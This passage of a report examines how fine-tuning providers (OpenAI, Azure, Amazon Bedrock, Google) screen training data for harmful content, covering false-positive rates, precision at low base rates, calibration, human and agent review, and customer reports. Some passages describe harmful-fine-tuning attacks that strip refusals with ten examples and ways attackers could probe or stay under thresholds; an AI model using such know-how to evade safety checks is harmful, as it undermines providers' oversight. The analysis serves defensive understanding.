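The limit also has to suit the size of the file. With $f$ = 0.5%, a clean file of 10,000 examples gets about 50 false flags, so a fixed limit of ten would almost always block it. A limit of 1% of the file would almost never block it, but would let through a file of that size with up to 100 flagged examples. The 1% limit is strict on small files. It blocks about 9% of clean files with 100 examples, because two false flags exceed the limit.

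### Errors that come together

The calculation so far assumes that the classifier's mistakes on different examples are independent. This is a poor assumption for training files, because the examples in a file usually share a subject and a style, and often a system message. If that message mentions stabbings because the model will help ambulance dispatchers, a classifier that reads it with every example may wrongly flag them all.

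Customers' reports fit this pattern. In the forum thread about image moderation, one customer estimated a false positive rate of about 0.5%, or 100 images out of 22,000. wguo6358, who started the thread, reported a rate of almost 80% for images of industrial settings, but later noticed that the images accidentally included human faces. Many of those flags were therefore probably correct under OpenAI's rules.

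A change to the classifier can also affect a whole file. *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* (Lin, 2025) describes resubmitting files that Azure had accepted a month earlier and having most of their images flagged as CAPTCHAs.

When errors are clustered, a clean file is more likely to get many flags but less likely to get any. Suppose that 90% of clean files are ordinary, with $f$ = 0.1%, and 10% are specialist, with $f$ = 4.1%, so the average is still 0.5%. With 1,000 examples per file, the chance of at least one flag falls from 99.3% to about 67%, because most ordinary files have few errors. But the chance of more than ten flags rises from 1.4% to about 10%, and nearly all the blocked files are specialist ones.

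Vets have the same problem when they test some of the animals in a herd to decide whether the herd is infected. Donald, Gardner and Wiggins (1994), in *Cut-off Points for Aggregate Herd Testing in the Presence of Disease Clustering*, model it with a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the error rate vary from herd to herd. In such a model, the variance of the number of false flags is:

$$\text{Var}(X) = nf(1-f)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

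Here $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on two examples in the same file. For 1,000 examples and $f$ = 0.5%, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 2.2 flags to 7.4. A provider that sets its limit from the average error rate alone will therefore block many more clean files than it expects.

### When few files are abusive

A file-level error rate of 1.4% sounds low, but its effect depends on how many of the uploads are abusive. Suppose customers upload 100,000 files, of which 100 are abusive, and the check blocks 95% of the abusive files and 1.4% of the others:

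| | Abusive | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 1,400 |
| Accepted | 5 | about 98,500 |

About 1,500 files are blocked and 95 of them are abusive, so the precision is about 6%. These inputs are illustrative, since no vendor publishes its rates. If one upload in a hundred were abusive instead of one in a thousand, precision would be about 41%. If false positives clustered as in the mixture above, the check would block about 10,000 innocent files and precision would fall below 1%.

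People often get this kind of calculation wrong. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) discusses a well-known question about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false positive rate. Only about 2% of those who test positive have the disease, but many people overlook how rare it is and guess far higher. The paper recommends using counts of people instead of percentages, which makes the mistake easier to avoid.

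Computer security has dealt with this problem for decades. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that an intrusion detection system is only useful if its false alarm rate is very low. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms on about one in a hundred harmless events, and the best on about one in a thousand. In the fine-tuning example, even with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, about half of the blocked files would be innocent. To reach 90% precision, the check could block no more than about one in 9,500 innocent files.

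### Choosing the limit

A rule with low precision can still be the right choice, because missing an abusive file may do far more damage than blocking a legitimate one. Suppose that each abusive file contains ten harmful examples and 990 clean ones, and that the classifier has 75% recall, a false-positive rate $f$ of 0.5% and independent errors. The rule that rejects files with more than ten flags then blocks about 77% of the abusive files. At the 21% recall that Qi and colleagues measured for OpenAI's public API, it blocks only about 10%.

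With 75% recall, rejecting a file on any flag would catch nearly all of the 100 abusive files, about 23 more than before, but it would block about 98,000 more innocent ones. A provider would prefer that rule only if it considered missing one abusive file worse than blocking 4,000 innocent ones.

In *Strategies for screening young stock for antibodies*, Humphry, Reeves and Gunn (2018) made a similar comparison for a cattle virus by simulating tests of five young animals per herd. Raising the cut-off from one positive animal to two increased the share of infected herds missed from about 7.5% to 25%. In a scenario with few infected herds, it also raised precision from about 7% to 71%. They suggest a higher cut-off early in an eradication programme and a lower one near the end, when a single missed herd could restart the spread. So rare infection doesn't by itself justify a lenient rule if each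 miss does enough harm.

Counting flags also discards information. Humphry and colleagues point out that several calves just below the limit for a positive test may be better evidence of infection than one calf just above it. Similarly, twenty training examples with scores of 0.45 produce no flags at a threshold of 0.5, although together they may be more worrying than a single example at 0.55.

A provider could add up the scores instead. If the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 45% of examples scored 0.45 are harmful, their sum is the expected number of harmful examples. For the twenty examples above, that is nine.

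In practice, the scores are often badly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine moderation models on 12 benchmarks of user requests and model answers, and found that they tended to be overconfident. One remedy that helped was temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score $z$ by a constant $T$ before turning it into a probability:

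$$s = \sigma(z/T)$$

When $T$ is above 1, this moves extreme scores towards 0.5. It doesn't change which examples score highest, so a provider that only counts flags could get the same decisions by moving its threshold. Calibration matters more for a rule that adds scores, because small errors accumulate over a large file. If a classifier gives each of 1,000 clean examples a score of 0.01, the scores add up to an estimate of ten harmful examples when there are none.

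### Reviewing blocked files

A second check can improve precision without making the first less strict. In the earlier example, people would review about 1,500 blocked files instead of all 100,000. If they judged 95% of the abusive files and 95% of the innocent ones correctly, they would uphold the block on about 90 abusive files and 70 innocent ones, which raises precision from 6% to 56%. They would also release about five abusive files that the first check had blocked.

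Disease testing uses the same approach. In *Occurrence and spread of influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection in Norwegian pig herds*, retesting every positive result meant that almost no uninfected herd was counted as infected. The benefit depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. A reviewer who reads only the flagged sentences, without knowing what the model is for, may misjudge many of the same files as the first check.

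Reviewing can also take a lot of work. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model that looks for attackers' commands among ordinary computer commands. In use, it produced far more false positives than its developers had expected, because real attacks were rare. They still preferred having analysts sort through the alerts to using a stricter model that might miss attacks.

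A provider can also review customers instead of files. The OpenAI employee in the image thread mentioned a trust tier for partners whose use cases the company had reviewed. Abuse should be rarer among these customers, so flags on their files are more likely to be false, which is a reason to give them a more lenient rule.

Automated reviewers could look at the whole job. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training file and both the original and the tuned model, and asked it for a risk score from 0 to 10. At a 1% false positive rate, the agent detected 56.2% of attacks that basic moderation of the data misses. If a provider ran the agent on all 100,000 files in the example, it would catch about 56 abusive ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so its precision would be no better than the first check's. It makes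 more sense as a second check on a smaller group of suspicious files.

The agent detected more attacks when it could draw on other audits. With access only to the data and the models, a single audit detected 5.6% of attacks at a threshold that produced no false positives. An agent that read the reports of ten such audits before deciding detected 49.4%. These rates are rough, because the harmless jobs in the test came from only five datasets. Some of those jobs also justifiably got high risk scores, because even the harmless data had weakened the models' refusals.

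## What OpenAI has disclosed about its check

OpenAI has published very little about its check on training data: one sentence about text, a standard error message, and a short policy on images. An employee added some detail on the company's forum in 2024, and many customers have posted there about rejected files. Anything beyond these sources is inference, and the sources themselves vary in reliability. Company documents give OpenAI's own account but can go out of date. The employee knew the system but may not have been speaking for the company. Each customer report describes what one person saw, usually without the data others would need to verify it.

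### Company documents on text

OpenAI's main document about the check dates from August 2023, when the company opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning. OpenAI wrote that it passes training data through its Moderation API and "a GPT-4 powered moderation system" to detect unsafe data and preserve the original model's safety features.

OpenAI's description mentions two components, the Moderation API and GPT-4, but doesn't explain how they work together. Both might process every example, or the cheaper Moderation API might filter which examples go to GPT-4. GPT-4 may have applied a written policy, as in the moderation method OpenAI described the same year, but the company hasn't confirmed this.

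The components have probably changed since then. OpenAI retired its older text-moderation models in October 2025 in favour of omni-moderation, and scheduled GPT-4 to shut down on 23 October 2026. These dates apply to customers, so OpenAI could still be running the old models internally. It has not published an updated description of the check.

Later documents focus on the finished model instead. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) refers to "layered safety mitigations" and gives automated tests of tuned models and monitoring of how customers use them as its two examples. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* mentions checks on all fine-tuned models but none on training data. The current guide to supervised fine-tuning doesn't describe the data check either.

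Customers know the check still exists because it rejects their files. According to the error message a customer quotes in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a rejected file either "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or "attempts to create model outputs" that violate them. The description of such a file changed from "invalid" in 2024 to "unsafe" by August 2025, but the grounds for rejection stayed the same.

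The words "too many" imply that OpenAI tolerates some violating examples, but the message doesn't specify the limit or whether it is a count or a share of the file. OpenAI drops images that break its rules, but it hasn't said whether it drops the tolerated text examples or trains on them.

The ground about model outputs is harder to interpret. It could cover a file with a single very dangerous answer, which per-example moderation could find. It could also mean that OpenAI judges what the file as a whole would teach the model. Because the message joins the two grounds with "or", a rejected customer can't tell which one applied.

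The check also covers validation files, according to a customer in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a 2025 forum thread. The service uses the examples in a validation file to measure progress during training but doesn't train on them, so they can't make the model more harmful. They can still cause the job to fail.

### The separate test of the finished model

Customers often confuse the data check with OpenAI's test of the finished model, which covers 13 categories of harm. OpenAI tells the customer which categories the model failed, but its message about a rejected file doesn't name a category.

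A job log from February 2026, which a customer posted in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, makes the order visible:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:31:07 | The service starts validating the training and validation files |
| 15:31:14 | Validation ends and the job joins the queue |
| 15:31:17 | Training starts |
| 16:18:34 | The tuned model is ready and its evaluation against the usage policies starts |
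| 16:29:37 | An internal error interrupts the evaluation, and the service tries again |

The log records the first checkpoint at step 873 and the next at step 1,746. OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each pass through the data, and each step uses at least one example, so the file probably had at least 873 examples. Validation took only seven seconds. A content check could have finished in that time if it scored many examples in parallel, but the log doesn't show whether it ran then or when the customer uploaded the file.

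A file can pass the data check and still produce a model that OpenAI blocks. *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs* describes a customer who had tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 examples without trouble, then used the same answers as the preferred responses in a preference file. OpenAI accepted the data but blocked the model after training.

OpenAI's test of the finished model and its public Moderation API are easy to confuse because each has 13 categories, but they share only nine. The other four in the test are advice that violates OpenAI's policies, propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data. OpenAI has not published which categories it uses to check training files.

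### The rule for images

OpenAI has a written rule for images. It scans them before training and excludes any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs. Its guide doesn't give reasons, but a model tuned to recognise faces or solve CAPTCHAs would have obvious abusive uses.

The rule depends on what an image shows, not on whether it is harmful, so a portrait of a consenting adult breaks it, as does a picture of a crowd at a football match. If the scan skips an image because it mistakes a plant for a person, the classifier has made an error. But when it skips a harmless portrait, the classifier has worked correctly, and a customer who complains is objecting to the rule.

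The public Moderation API can't be enforcing this rule. In *We've added support for vision fine-tuning*, a customer whose images OpenAI kept filtering out ran them through the API. The result they posted had no category for people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs, and its highest score was about 0.01, for violence. OpenAI must therefore use another classifier for at least this part of the check. This is an inference, but a strong one, because it rests on OpenAI's own lists of excluded images and API categories.

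### What an employee added

In autumn 2024, Will Hang, an OpenAI employee, answered customers in wguo6358's thread about rejected images. OpenAI credits him in its announcement of fine-tuning for GPT-4o, so he was close to the product. But his remarks were informal, and at one point he wrote that he didn't know what he was allowed to say.

Hang explained why the error messages are vague and acknowledged that the moderation systems sometimes block images incorrectly. He also said he wished OpenAI had "better precision around which datasets were harmful". This is the closest thing to a public statement about the check's accuracy, and it includes no figures.

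Hang wrote that OpenAI generally tells customers why it skipped examples, but not which ones. He made an exception for examples that are "outright in violation" and block the entire file. This suggests at least two levels of response for images, in which OpenAI skips an example for an ordinary violation and blocks the whole file for a serious one.

In one case, Hang looked up wguo6358's file and listed the positions of 12 flagged examples among the first 16. OpenAI therefore keeps a record of which examples the check flagged, at least for images, but chooses not to show it to customers. His list is also the best direct evidence that the image check judges examples one at a time.

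Another customer in the thread wanted to label AI-generated cartoon characters and assumed that the classifier couldn't distinguish them from real people. Hang replied that the policy counts cartoons as people because even cartoon representations could enable harmful uses.

Hang promised clearer messages, and later messages give reasons. One customer learned that OpenAI had skipped 13 examples with manga drawings because they contained faces and people. But in *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, the message to the customer with the plant photos listed five reasons together. Two were technical, so the customer couldn't tell how many examples had failed on content.

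All of these remarks concern images. Customers describe even less feedback for text. A customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* asked why OpenAI was "no longer letting us know" which lines had violated a category. If that customer remembered correctly, OpenAI used to identify those lines.

### Files that pass the public Moderation API

The most common complaint about text is that OpenAI rejects files in which its public classifier, the Moderation API, flags nothing. Customers had good reason to expect the file check and the classifier to give the same result. When an academic researcher asked for help with a rejected file in 2024, OpenAI's support team recommended checking the data in advance with the Moderation API. The source for this advice is the support team's email, which the researcher posted on the forum.

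It often didn't work:

- A customer in *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files* removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the API flagged, and OpenAI still rejected the rest.
- Another customer took the highest score in any category across the whole file. It was 0.12, and the job failed.
- In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread from October 2025, a customer set the threshold for omni-moderation at 0.001. No example exceeded it, but OpenAI rejected the file for every GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o model the customer tried.

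If OpenAI uses the same classifier with a lower threshold, that would explain the result for the October 2025 file only if the threshold in at least one category were below 0.001, which would be implausibly strict. Adding up the scores doesn't explain the result much better. If the file had 1,000 examples with scores below 0.001, the scores in any one category would add up to less than one expected harmful example.

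The 2023 announcement offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI disclosed two components of its check, and customers can call only one of them, the Moderation API. A file that passes the Moderation API can still fail the other component, which can apply different rules. The error message is consistent with this, since it refers to OpenAI's usage policies, which govern how customers may use its products, rather than to the API's categories.

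Political content may be one of the differences. One customer used a script to remove every line in which any message scored above 0.001, then had to delete by hand a few lines that mentioned politics. The file was accepted only after being cut from 120 lines to 15. Others in the same thread had trouble with campaign emails and with short political statements from a public research dataset. The Moderation API has no category for politics, but the test of the finished model has one for propaganda. However, much of the data in these reports also contained crude language, and nobody reported a controlled comparison.

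Mismatches also occur in the other direction. One customer in the thread successfully trained on some examples that the Moderation API had flagged. This doesn't prove that those examples passed the hidden check, because the file may have had too few violations to exceed the limit.

The customer in *Fine tuning is almost impossible* uploaded files that each contained ten copies of one entry. The customer reported that OpenAI rejected some of these files, and that flagged entries scored as low as 0.000064 in the Moderation API. Ten identical examples have no pattern across them to detect, so the entry itself must have caused the rejections. OpenAI may also judge files as a whole, but these reports of low-scoring rejected files don't establish that it does.

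Customers sometimes compare the check's decisions with ChatGPT's responses to the same prompts. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, a customer building a therapy assistant entered the prompts from a rejected file into ChatGPT one by one and got good answers. This tests only the prompts, not the customer's own answers in the file, which are what the model would learn.

### Different results for the same data

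Customers also report that OpenAI accepts a file for one job and rejects it for another. These reports fall into three groups, which suggest different causes.

OpenAI probably applies a stricter check to newer models than to GPT-3.5. The academic researcher had run the same task on GPT-3.5 before OpenAI rejected it for GPT-4o mini in 2024. The check could have changed between those two jobs, but in October 2025 another customer reported that a dataset still worked on GPT-3.5 and failed on the newer models. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. It may be because a more capable model can do more damage if a customer misuses it, or because OpenAI never moved GPT-3.5 to its newer system. If the check is stricter for newer models, the fact that Qi and colleagues got harmful files past the check for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 is weak evidence about what happens with GPT-4.1.

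Other reports describe outcomes that changed over time. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, the customer had used all of the data in earlier jobs without problems, and then nearly every new job failed. A second customer in the October 2025 thread complained of spending time and money on a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later. A new classifier, a lower threshold or a revised policy would each produce this result.

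In one case, a customer ran two jobs at the same time with the same training and validation data, but labelled the instructions "system" in one and "developer" in the other. Both are names for the role that holds the application's instructions. One job finished and OpenAI rejected the other. The classifier might be sensitive to the label, the service might have had a fault, or the verdicts might vary at random, as can happen when a language model generates them. A change of policy over time can't explain the difference.

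Random variation matters most for files near the limit. Suppose a hypothetical file has 20 borderline examples, the check flags each with a probability of 50%, and the service rejects any file with more than ten flags. If the verdicts are independent, the service would reject this file about 41% of the time, and two identical submissions would get different results about 48% of the time with no change to the system. A single pair of jobs can't show whether OpenAI's check behaves this way.

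Some customers got small subsets of a file accepted when the full file failed. A limit on the number of flags would explain this, because a smaller file usually has fewer flags. But the subsets might also have left out the worst examples by chance.

The service can label a file "unsafe" when it has only failed to read it. In *Vision finetuning*, a customer reused a file of ten image examples that had worked months earlier. The job failed after three hours, and the service returned a message with two parts, first that the file was unsafe and then that there was an error processing the images.

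Other complaints concern the test of the finished model. The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* trained a new model on an old dataset with the same settings and random seed, and it failed a test that the earlier model had passed. Someone replied on the forum that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. The case shows that this test's results can change too, but it isn't evidence about the data check.

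None of these reports gives an error rate. According to OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024), hundreds of thousands of developers had fine-tuned its models on text, and customers whose files passed had little reason to post about it. The rejected files are mostly private, so outsiders can't check whether they were as harmless as their owners believed. For example, wguo6358 was sure that the industrial images were clean, but they turned out to contain faces.

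### What OpenAI has not published

The public record leaves the following open:

- **The model.** OpenAI hasn't named the successor to the GPT-4-based system, if there is one, or published the policy that it applies to training data.
- **What the check reads.** The classifier might score whole conversations, separate messages or only the answers. Customers have tried both whole conversations and single messages with the public API, and neither reliably predicted the result.
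- **The thresholds.** There are at least two, one for flagging an example and one for the number or share of flags that makes a file fail. Both could differ between models.
- **The error rates.** OpenAI has published accuracy figures for omni-moderation, but none for the check on training files.
- **The share of files it blocks.** Without this, nobody outside the company can tell whether the forum complaints describe a rare nuisance or a common one.

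Publishing the thresholds would help attackers stay just below them, so OpenAI has a security reason to withhold them. This reason is weaker for the share of files blocked or the overall false positive rate, because an attacker couldn't use either figure to work out how to change a particular file.

### The closure of the service

Outsiders have little time left to test any of this. OpenAI originally planned to let its remaining customers start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027, but it has since moved the date forward. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a checklist from 4 December, quotes OpenAI's notice of the change and gives the new cutoff as 15 December 2026. With the other dates from OpenAI, the timetable is now:

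| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start new jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano |
| 15 December 2026 | Last day for new self-serve jobs, previously 6 January 2027 |
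| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions |

OpenAI's deprecations page gives no reason for closing the service and does not connect the closure to abuse or moderation. The customer who quoted OpenAI's email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the company wanted to save money.

The promise that existing tuned models will keep running applies only until their base models are shut down. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 in the final days before the cutoff will be able to use the tuned model for about a month. OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but customers must arrange it with its sales team.

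## What Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others have disclosed

Microsoft also lets customers fine-tune OpenAI's models, on Azure. It checks the training data for harmful content and has described this check in more detail than OpenAI has described its own. Amazon's only documentation of a content check for Anthropic's models is one error message. Google's guide to tuning its Gemini models doesn't describe any content check.

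A check on uploads only restrains customers who have to use the provider's service. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can train the model without asking. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven AI companies as of July 2025 in *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025). DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their frontier models, with no safeguards designed to resist tampering. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept theirs private and offered fine-tuning of some models through hosted services. The institute wrote of all three that "safety mitigations are in place", but didn't describe them.

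### The Azure procedure

Microsoft calls its check on training data an RAI check, short for "responsible AI". Its 2025 description covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, and sets out two evaluations, one before training and one after:

1. As part of the data import job, the service automatically evaluates the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm.
2. If it finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails. The customer gets a message that names the categories and asks them to fix the data and try again.
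3. Otherwise, the service trains the model.
4. Before the customer can deploy the model, the service simulates conversations with it and measures how often its answers are harmful in the same four categories.
5. If the rate is too high in any category, the customer can't deploy the model. A second message names the categories and suggests reviewing the training data.

Microsoft doesn't charge for the job in either case. When it announced the evaluations, Microsoft suggested that customers whose models fail should revise their data or use case and resubmit.

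When Microsoft tests the finished model, it allows harmful answers up to an acceptable rate. For the data check, it mentions only a severity level, which suggests that one example above that level is enough to fail the job. But Microsoft doesn't say this outright, and its description would also fit a check that allows a small number of such examples.

Customers can't change the thresholds, and their custom content filters don't affect the evaluations. Azure lets approved organisations modify the filters on their deployed models, so an organisation may have permission to run a model on violent text but not to train it on the same text. Ayala, whose organisation was in this position, asked on Microsoft's forum in February 2025 whether the approval could extend to training, and got no answer. Microsoft doesn't explain why it treats the two separately. One possible reason is that a filter setting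 affects only one deployment, whereas training changes the model wherever the customer deploys it.

Microsoft also says it runs the evaluations in private workspaces, in the same geography as the customer's Azure resource. It says it doesn't store training data in connection with them, and keeps only the final verdict on whether the customer can deploy the model. If it keeps no other record, its staff would have to rerun the check to find out which examples the check had flagged. At OpenAI, by contrast, Will Hang could look up the positions of wguo6358's flagged images.

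The description leaves out how the service reads a record. This matters for a feature described in *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Microsoft's main customer guide. Customers can give an assistant message a weight of 0 or 1. The model doesn't learn from a message with a weight of 0, but the message stays in the conversation as context. In the guide's example, a plain answer about the biggest city in France has a weight of 0, and the sarcastic version that follows has a weight of 1.

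A customer could use the same feature to train a model to recover from a mistake. The record would contain a rude reply with a weight of 0, a complaint from the user, and an apology with a weight of 1. A check that ignores the weights would judge the rude reply as if the model would learn it. Microsoft's description of its data check doesn't mention weights, so it is unclear whether the check ignores them.

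### What a rejected customer learns

Microsoft's sample message lists only the harm categories ("failed RAI checks for harm types: [hate_fairness, self_harm, violence]"). The messages that customers have posted contain a little more detail.

The error message Cohen received in October 2024 had a field for the harmful lines in each category. The field was empty in his post, and he complained that Azure's web interface didn't show which rows were the problem. Ayala's message, four months later, also gave a count and had a heading for line numbers, but her post ends at that heading. She may have removed the numbers, or the service may not have supplied any. Neither post shows that customers receive line numbers.

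Ayala's message also begins with "Validation file", so Azure, like OpenAI, checks the examples it uses only to measure progress.

The 2026 instructions for coding agents on SkillsMP, which appear to be a copy of Microsoft's own, include a script for customers who get the error "User data has failed data safety check". The script sends the rows to Azure AI Content Safety, lists those that the classifier flags, and can write a new file with only the rows that passed. Customers would have little use for it if the error message identified every flagged row, so they probably still don't get a complete list.

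The public service should predict the results of the RAI check better than OpenAI's Moderation API does, because it uses the same four categories and a severity scale. Customers still have to guess the cut-off, since Microsoft hasn't published it. But failed jobs are free, so a customer or an attacker can find a cut-off that works by trial and error, though this takes some time.

Cohen had used OpenAI's API instead, and his file still failed after he removed the conversations it flagged. The script he posted defines a threshold of 0.001 but never uses it, so it removed only the conversations that OpenAI's classifier flagged at its own, unpublished thresholds. It also scored each message separately, so the classifier couldn't use the rest of the conversation as context. His result therefore doesn't show that Microsoft rejects text with near-zero scores, as some customers have reported that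 OpenAI does.

### Azure in 2026

Microsoft has added tunable models to Azure since it wrote its description in 2025. In May 2026 its guide listed eleven. Seven were closed OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1, o4-mini, and GPT-5 in a private preview. The other four, which Microsoft calls open-source, were Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral's Ministral-3B. The 2025 description names only two of the eleven, along with GPT-4, which was no longer on the list.

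The data check probably covers more than those two models. According to the SkillsMP instructions, data for reinforcement fine-tuning has to pass Azure's content moderation. The guide lists only o4-mini and GPT-5 for this method, and the 2025 description names neither. There is no similar evidence for the four open-source models. A check on those models would achieve less, because their weights are public and a customer whose file fails could tune the same model elsewhere.

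In May 2026, the service also still tested the finished model. Customers can pause a job on an OpenAI model and deploy the partly trained version, but only after the service has completed its safety evaluations, so they can't avoid the test by stopping training early.

Microsoft's page on the evaluations has moved. Open Skill Index's *Agent-Skills microsoft-foundry-classic*, a third-party copy of a documentation index from 2026, lists it under Foundry (classic), the documentation for the older version of Microsoft's AI platform. This suggests that Microsoft hasn't withdrawn the page, but not that it has updated it. Some of Microsoft's other documents are out of date. In April 2026, its transparency note on its OpenAI models still listed only text and code models as tunable, while the guide from May covers tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on images. The severity rule and the fixed thresholds could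 also have changed since 2025.

The SkillsMP instructions contain one hint of a wider policy. They list a content safety block at deployment as a common error and give the cause as training data dense with personal information, which none of the four published categories covers. Either the test of the finished model covers more categories than Microsoft described in 2025, or models trained on such data tend to fail in one of the four for some other reason.

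Azure, like OpenAI, requires at least ten examples, and Microsoft also tells customers in the guide that so few won't noticeably influence the model's responses. This may be true for a company teaching a model its house style, but it is wrong where safety is concerned. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with only ten examples, so a provider has no reason to treat the smallest files as harmless.

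A file that uploads successfully may still fail the RAI check. The upload checks described in the guide cover the file's format, text encoding and size, which must be under 512 MB.

Microsoft has other safeguards once a model passes both evaluations and the customer deploys it. Its code of conduct for OpenAI models prohibits the same uses for tuned models as for the originals. Azure also filters live traffic, using what Microsoft now calls guardrails, and runs separate models that look for abuse.

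### Images on Azure

For images, Azure drops the offending examples instead of rejecting the whole file. As of November 2025, Microsoft skipped any image that contained people, faces or CAPTCHAs, and advised customers to remove such images. OpenAI's rule is nearly the same but lists children separately. If the service skips too many images, the job fails, as Hassan K's did.

It isn't clear whether Microsoft or OpenAI runs the image check. When Lin asked about the sudden CAPTCHA flags in March 2025, a moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that OpenAI had probably made its detection stricter, and quoted OpenAI's image policy in support. If the moderator was right, Azure uses OpenAI's image check, and a change at OpenAI can break a Microsoft customer's files without warning. But the moderator was guessing, and the two companies' rules would also match if each ran its own system to enforce an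 agreed policy.

The text checks differ more clearly. Microsoft's check uses four categories and a severity level, while OpenAI's error message refers to violations of its usage policies. The same text file could therefore pass one check and fail the other, even if the customer were tuning the same model.

### Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon sells access to its own and other companies' models through its cloud service Bedrock. In July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, customers could use Bedrock to fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's older and smaller models.

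The evidence that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, checks the content of training data is an error listed in its *Troubleshooting model customization issues*. In the 2026 edition for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, AWS tells the customer that "automated tests" have flagged the job because it includes materials "potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's third-party license terms". It advises the customer to make sure that nothing in the training data conflicts with Anthropic's usage policies.

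The standard is therefore Anthropic's, although Amazon runs the service. AWS doesn't say which company designed the tests or which runs them. A usage policy can also cover many harms outside Azure's four categories, such as fraud and malware.

The error applies to the whole job, and the message would be the same whether the tests score each example separately and add up the results or look for patterns across the file. It doesn't name a category, count the violations or identify any lines, so a rejected customer learns even less than on Azure. AWS also doesn't explain how much material it takes to trigger the error, or whether the tests run before training starts.

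AWS tells customers to contact support, both in its error message and in its advice for cases where the problem persists after they have checked their data. Azure's error message only tells them to fix the data and try again. A customer whose data was wrongly flagged would need support staff to overrule the tests, but AWS doesn't explain whether they can.

### Amazon's own models

The troubleshooting list contains no content error for Amazon's own Nova models or for any other model that isn't Anthropic's. The list's other entries cover permissions, file formats, examples that are too long and internal faults.

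A second official list, the 2026 copy of AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?*, covers regions, permissions, formats and image dimensions but doesn't mention content. It includes the error "failed during preprocessing", which AWS attributes to badly formatted data. Ayala's content failure on Azure appeared under the heading "Preprocessing Summary", so a customer who moves between the two services could easily misread the Bedrock error as a content failure.

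A September 2026 copy of AWS's *Responsible use* page for the first version of Nova lists the kinds of content that Amazon aims to moderate when developing the model, including self-harm, illegal drugs, violence, child abuse, misinformation, malware and hate. AWS advises customers who encounter moderation to review and rewrite their prompts. It also promises not to store or review prompts and answers on Bedrock. These statements concern the use of a finished model. The page mentions customised versions of Nova only to describe how customers can connect to them securely, control access and encrypt their data.

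The lack of any mention is only weak evidence that Amazon has no check for Nova, because the second error list also omits the error for Anthropic's models, which the first list documents. Someone who read only the second list might wrongly conclude that Bedrock never checks the content of training data.

### Google's Gemini models

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, as of July 2026, describes the whole tuning process. Customers choose a model and a region, set the training options or accept the defaults, and select a file of examples, preferably at least 100 to 500. They can also add a validation file and have the service evaluate the tuned model when training ends. Once the job succeeds, they can test the model on a chat page.

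None of these steps checks the content of the data. The automatic evaluation isn't a safety test either, since it is optional and the customer chooses the metric, which is fluency in the guide's example. Nothing in the guide corresponds to Azure's second evaluation, which takes place after training and before the customer can use the model.

Google Cloud also has an overview of the safety tools for Gemini, in a June 2026 copy, and all of them act on the use of a model:

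- A fixed filter is designed to block child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text.
- Adjustable filters cover harassment, hate, and sexual or dangerous content. They check the model's responses but not the prompts, and customers set how likely or severe the content must be before the filter blocks it.
- A paid service called Model Armor screens both prompts and responses.
- Customers can send prompts and responses to a second Gemini model, with instructions on what to allow.

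Google may be relying on these filters instead of checking the data. The Future of Life Institute's entry for Google would fit this, because it links to the Gemini API's safety settings. Because the filters are separate from the model, fine-tuning can't weaken them the way it weakens the model's own refusals. However, a customer who wanted a harmful model could set the adjustable filters to block only the most clearly harmful responses. The fixed filter would still apply, but it covers only two kinds of content. Google's overview also doesn't specify which of the tools work with tuned models.

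The two pages show only that a customer who follows Google's instructions for tuning Gemini gets no warning that the content of a file could be a problem. It's quite possible that Google checks tuning data and documents this elsewhere, for example in its terms of service or error messages, just as Microsoft describes its RAI check on a different page from its upload checks. Google could also run a check without announcing it, to give attackers less information.

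### The services compared

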